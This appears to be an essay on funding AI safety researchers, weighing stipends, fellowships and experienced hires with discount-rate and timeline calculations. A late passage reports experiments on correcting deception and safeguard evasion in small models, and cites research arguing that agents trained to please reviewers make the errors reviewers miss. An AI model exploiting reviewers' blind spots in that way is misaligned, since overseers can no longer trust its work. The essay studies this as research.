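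Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a comparison in Arb's report between paying an independent researcher $80,000 for a year and producing a new one for $40,000. He called it a false equivalence because a funder can't pay good researchers until they have been trained. He recommended judging each programme by how well it does its own part, and giving more money to the parts that limit the others. The QARY model can't identify those parts because it evaluates each programme separately. It also doesn't account for limits on supervisors or posts, so if ten programmes were each expected to produce 50 QARYs, their estimates would add up to 500 even if their graduates were competing for the same mentors.

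### Converting AI Safety Camp into QARYs

In January 2024 a reader of Arb Research's new assessment of AI Safety Camp asked how the camp would compare with the programmes in the model. Sam Holton, who carried out the assessment, replied with a rough estimate. He assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten quality-adjusted, discounted years of research. That works out to about 333 QARYs per $1 million, which would put the camp level with the undergraduate stipends. Holton thought the result was similar to the summer course's, but the course's final score is only 19.

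Joel Becker replied that 333 was much too high. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, even an endless career is worth only five years of research done now, so nobody can supply ten years' worth. Holton had also counted every recruit as a full scientist, although the model values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist.

Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, the discounted value of ten consecutive years, and assumed that half the recruits become scientists and the rest contribute nothing. These changes lowered the estimate to about 75 per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before recruits enter the field would halve it to about 38.

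Even 38 isn't comparable with the scores in the Center's table, because Holton didn't adjust for topic. If the new researchers work on something with a relevance of 10, the figure becomes 380. Using Arb's lower main estimate of $12,000 per researcher would multiply either number by 2.5, so the camp could score anywhere from 38 to about 950. The low end is well below the student group's score, and the high end is more than double the prize's. A proper comparison would need both the camp's participants and a similar group who never attended to report their jobs and topics several years later.

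### Bringing the model up to date

The Center for AI Safety published its code and invited people who disagreed to build their own models. One reader asked whether the Center had changed its mix of programmes because of the results, or whether it still relied on the approach. A funder using the 2023 numbers today should replace some of them.

Prices are the easiest part of the model to update. Arb estimates that an American graduate student costs $60,000 a year, rather than the Center's $50,000. Using Arb's figure would lower the doctoral student's score from 35 to 29, which is a small change next to the uncertainty about her ability.

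The assumption that scientist-equivalence stays fixed is a more serious problem. If AI tools take over much routine technical work, as the employers MATS interviewed expect, an engineer's weight might fall over her career, while the weight of someone who can start new lines of research might rise. This would affect student programmes most, because nearly all the research they pay for would happen after the change.

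## Comparing costs when the research starts in different years

The near-tie between the undergraduate stipends and the prize in the Center for AI Safety's model depends partly on its 20 per cent discount rate. A funder who disagrees with that rate can redo the comparison without rebuilding the model. For each programme, she can use her own discount rate to convert an additional researcher's work into an equivalent number of years of research done today, then divide the programme's spending per additional researcher by that number.

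### What a later start costs

Let d be the research discount rate. A year of research that begins t years from now is then worth (1 − d)^t of a year done now. At a rate of 20 per cent, a year of research that begins eight years from now is worth 0.8^8, or about 0.17, of a year done now, so it would take about six such years to match one today. Eight years is roughly how long someone starting the third year of a degree needs to finish it and complete a doctorate.

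Researchers also leave. If 10 per cent go each year, which is an assumption, a person who starts in one year contributes 0.8 of a present research year in her first year of work. Her second year's research is worth 0.64, but there is only a 90 per cent chance that she is still there to do it, so it adds 0.58. The third year adds 0.41, and the whole career comes to about 2.9. With a as the share who leave each year and s as the number of years until she starts, the general formula is

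present research years = (1 − d)^s / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − a))

Someone with the same career who starts in eight years is worth about 0.6. A programme for students that far from research therefore has to be about 4.8 times cheaper per additional researcher than one for people who can start next year. If the programme for people who can start next year spends $200,000 per additional researcher, the one for students has to spend less than $42,000.

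| Yearly discount | Present research years, starting in one year | Starting in eight years | How many times cheaper the later start must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.16 | 12 |

The share of people who leave each year affects how much each person is worth, but it doesn't change the last column as long as both groups leave at the same rate. If the people who start next year left at 20 per cent a year and the students at 10 per cent, the 4.8 would fall to 3.7. These rates exclude students who drop out before doing any research. Those students reduce the number of additional researchers, so the cost should already account for them.

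### Where the 20 per cent comes from

The Center for AI Safety argues that early work shapes a growing field. Subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and someone who joins three other researchers has far more influence on what the field studies than someone who joins 300. The Center guesses that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, had begun one year earlier, it would now have 20 per cent more researchers. It also considers a discount rate of 30 per cent plausible, and says the rate would be higher if advanced AI were to arrive sooner.

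Growth figures for the whole field are roughly consistent with the 20 per cent figure. Technical AI safety grew from about 300 people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, or 26 per cent a year. Had the field started a year later and grown at the same rate, it would be about 21 per cent smaller today. But this is the effect of delaying everyone, and a funder is usually deciding about one more person. Someone who founds a research topic a year sooner may well bring the whole topic forward, but someone who joins an established field to work on a problem that others defined probably doesn't. For the second person, the case for using 20 per cent must rest mostly on how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

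The opposing view is that the most useful safety work needs better models and concepts than anyone has yet. For example, nobody could study how AI agents behave over several days of work until such agents existed. If research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, a year of research now is worth only 0.23 of a year of research done eight years from now, and the student programme could cost 3.6 times as much per additional researcher and still break even. Anyone who holds this view needs to set a date when that growth ends, because if careers have no fixed end, the value of later work rises faster than people leave and the total grows without limit.

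The Center replied in 2023 that future systems were increasingly likely to be built from deep learning and large language models, which already showed forms of deception and power-seeking. It added that benchmarks stay useful even if the architecture changes, but conceded that research on power-seeking and deception would become more relevant once language-model agents were established. Those agents are now established, so both sides may have been right about different years. Researchers had much better things to study in 2026 than in 2023, but that doesn't show that waiting another eight years would be worthwhile.

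The choice of discount rate can also change the ranking of programmes that all serve students. In the Center's tests, the university student group, whose doctoral students start research soon, ranked first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

### Salaries, persistence and scale

The Center's programme costs leave out participants' later salaries. To set the cost of training someone against the cost of hiring an experienced scientist, a funder can add the salary she expects to pay:

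cost per present research year = (T + w × Y)/V

Here T is the spending per additional researcher, w is the yearly salary, Y is the number of years the funder pays it, and V is the value of those years of work, measured in present research years. Y is zero if a university or an AI company will employ the researcher. Y is also zero if another safety charity will employ her, but her salary still comes out of the field's money for research.

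A salary due in the future costs less today, because the funder can invest the money in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, the funder needs to set aside about $102,000 now to pay $150,000 in eight years. This saving doesn't make up for the delay, because it is only a third of the cost, while a research discount of 20 per cent a year removes five sixths of the research's value over the same period.

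Grants have the reverse problem. If a $300,000 grant buys one year of work from a scientist who then returns to her old subject, it costs $300,000 per present research year. If she stays in safety, with the same 10 per cent yearly chance of leaving as everyone else, and other employers pay her from the second year, the grant buys about 3.6 present research years at $84,000 each. Myers's biomedical scientists fell in between, because the effect of their grants faded after four to five years. A funder can't learn which case applies from a report written when the grant ends, and would have to check what the scientist is working on some years later.

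Stipends may be as hard to scale as socials. At $2,500 per student, a funder with $5 million would have to find 2,000 students and people to give them research projects, and the later students would presumably be less promising than the Center's two dozen. The cost of the next researcher is what matters to a funder with money to spend. If a programme's first $1 million adds ten researchers and its second adds four, the average cost is about $143,000 per researcher, but the last four cost $250,000 each.

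MATS has published the kind of figure this comparison needs, the cost of each additional fellow. Kidd put it at $40,800 when the programme was raising money to grow from 100 to 120 fellows in its summer and winter rounds and to add an autumn round. It doesn't show whether the 115th fellow is as likely as the 15th to become a researcher because of the programme. Hiring also gets more expensive with scale. With a supply elasticity of 2, a campaign large enough to raise pay across the field would raise the cost of a hire from $300,000 to $450,000.

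### A stipend, a fellowship and an experienced hire

The next table sets out one version of the three-way comparison. Several of the inputs are guesses, and anyone can replace them.

| Assumption | Student stipend | Mentored fellowship | Experienced hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $2,500 | $40,800 | $300,000 for the first year |
| Chance that the money adds a researcher | 2% | 20% | 100% |
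| Cost per additional researcher | $125,000 | $204,000 | $300,000 |
| Research starts | In eight years | In one year | Now |
| Salary once working | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The stipend is the Center's 2023 figure of about $2,100, rounded up for inflation. The 2 per cent is the chance of becoming a research scientist in the Center's simplest example, which assumes that none of those students were already on that path. For the fellowship, the 20 per cent assumes that 80 per cent of fellows enter the field and 60 per cent would have done so anyway. The hire's price is based on *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, equivalent to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. That was the rate for a task of a few hours, so a permanent post might pay less. The hire comes from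 outside the field and would not have done safety work otherwise. The junior salary of $150,000 is an assumption.

For all three, 10 per cent of researchers leave each year, a year's work is equally useful whoever does it, and only the first five years of work count. Five years is about as far ahead as anyone could defend a plan at the moment. This limit reduces the value of the person who starts next year from 2.9 to 2.3 present research years, and that of the student from 0.6 to 0.48.

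| Who pays the salaries | Yearly discount | Stipend | Fellowship | Experienced hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers (for the hire, from year two) | 0% | $31,000 | $50,000 | $73,000 |
| Other employers (for the hire, from year two) | 20% | $260,000 | $89,000 | $104,000 |
| Other employers (for the hire, from year two) | 30% | $890,000 | $120,000 | $123,000 |
| The funder, all five years | 0% | $181,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
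| The funder, all five years | 20% | $1.5 million | $355,000 | $427,000 |
| The funder, all five years | 30% | $5.3 million | $480,000 | $505,000 |

With no discounting, the stipend is the cheapest way to buy a year of research. The fellowship becomes cheaper than the stipend at a discount rate of about 7 per cent if other employers pay the salaries, and at less than 2 per cent if the funder pays them. On these inputs, a funder therefore doesn't need a discount rate as high as the Center's 20 per cent to prefer the fellowship.

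The eight-year wait accounts for most of the stipend's high cost. If a student skipped the doctorate and started work three years from now, the stipend would cost $85,000 per present research year instead of $260,000, slightly less than the fellowship. She would probably need a fellowship place first, and adding $40,800 for that raises the figure to $112,000. Stipends for final-year students who want to go straight into research may therefore be worth funding even at a discount rate too high to justify stipends for future doctoral students.

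The fellowship and the experienced hire are too close to rank. At 20 per cent, the hire matches the fellowship if her work is worth about a fifth more per year than a recent fellow's, which many employers would think she could easily achieve. She also takes up less of a supervisor's time. But if half the people a funder hires would have gone into safety anyway, both of the hire's figures double and the fellowship is clearly ahead.

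The fellowship's price may also be out of date. For its winter 2027 round, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing, which comes to up to $62,000 over 12 weeks before housing, meals and travel. At that price, the fellowship costs $134,000 per present research year when others pay the salaries, which is more than the hire costs. However, the table leaves out the research that fellows do during the fellowship. At a 20 per cent effect, the fellowship trains five people for each researcher it adds, and those five do 60 weeks of supervised research in total.

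### Fast and slow forecasts

Under a constant discount rate, research loses value smoothly the later it is done. Many people in AI safety expect a more abrupt drop, because they think AI systems will take over most research within a few years and make the work humans planned to do afterwards much less valuable. People disagree about how soon this will happen, and some forecasts changed substantially during 2026.

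In April, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. By August, the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

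In November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. In August the group's models had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. The group's simple extrapolations now give arrival dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

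*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues for the slow forecast using data that OpenAI and Google released on real tasks inside their own companies. AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and the gap grew between June and October. The essay also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the main support for the fast forecast is weaker.

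Both measurements can be accurate. A system that reliably finishes only short tasks can still speed up a researcher who checks its work every 15 minutes. A laboratory full of such researchers might work much faster than before, but this wouldn't mean that the laboratory could soon do without them.

Past results somewhat favour the forecasters who expected faster AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The underestimates of benchmarks and products over those 18 months are some evidence about the next two years, but fully automating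 research is a bigger step than any advance in that period.

A funder can put an end date directly into the comparison by giving no value to human research after that date. This table uses such a date, with the same 20 per cent discount and with other employers paying the salaries.

| Human research stops mattering | Stipend | Fellowship | Experienced hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two years | No research in time | $255,000 | $174,000 |
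| In five years | No research in time | $98,000 | $104,000 |
| In ten years | $433,000 | $89,000 | $104,000 |

Few people are certain enough about the end date to pick one row. A funder who gives equal odds to an end in two years and to no end within 15 would pay $130,000 per present research year through the hire, $131,000 through the fellowship and $517,000 through the stipend. If part of her 20 per cent discount rate already reflects the possibility that AI might soon take over, adding an end date counts that possibility twice.

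The risk that human research loses its value can also be treated as an annual rate instead of a date, and combined with the discount. If the 20 per cent reflects only the advantage of early work, a further 10 per cent chance each year that human research loses its value raises the total discount to 28 per cent a year. The student programme then has to be ten times cheaper instead of 4.8 times.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent. It warns against plans that need more time than that, and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. The forecasts depend on policy. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement. If governments reached one, today's undergraduates might have time to contribute, so the case for paying for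 their training depends partly on whether someone slows the field down.

### Research that AI agents can already do

Setting the value of human research to zero on a given date is crude, because AI won't take over every kind of safety work at once. The experiment behind the $150 hourly rate shows which kind it may take over first. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues had teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round safeguards. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw its score on public safety tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour into the small model, and methods that noticeably damaged the small model's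 general abilities didn't count.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors, so a team of five reached that point for around $130, while one eight-hour human proposal cost up to $1,200.

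The contest favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the humans had one attempt and never saw a score. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates its result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

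Another result of the experiment is more worrying for anyone who plans to train researchers. The agents did about as well in the 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in the 30 where they started from a human's idea. Human guidance on where to begin had no detectable benefit for a fault that researchers have already defined and can measure.

A student who spends the next several years learning to run this kind of experiment may therefore find that agents do it for a few dollars an hour. This possibility is a reason to discount her future work by more than 20 per cent a year, regardless of one's view of the forecasts. It also matters for fellowships that train Iterators, the type of researcher small employers most wanted to hire in 2024.

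Other safety work has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is unreliable. Examples are deciding whether good test results mean that a more capable system will behave well in use, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same hidden assumptions. The paper argues that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to notice, and that many copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Later experiments expose such errors in other sciences, but in AI safety a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

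If they are right, people who can do this work well could become more valuable as agents get cheaper, because each would have far more results to judge. It doesn't follow that training more people would supply that judgement, since human reviewers' systematic errors are half of the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran an earlier experiment with agents, say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents that take over the measurable problems would free people to work on the rest, but mostly people who already know enough to choose a problem. This suggests giving more weight to experienced hires than to fellows, and more to fellows than to students.

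Stipends still let a funder put off the expensive parts of a student's training, an advantage the cost tables don't include. A $2,500 stipend commits the funder to nothing further. By 2028 the funder will know whether the fast forecasts were right and can then decide whether to pay for the doctorate. Supporting 100 students this year risks $250,000 on the slow forecast being right, which is less than one experienced researcher costs for a year.
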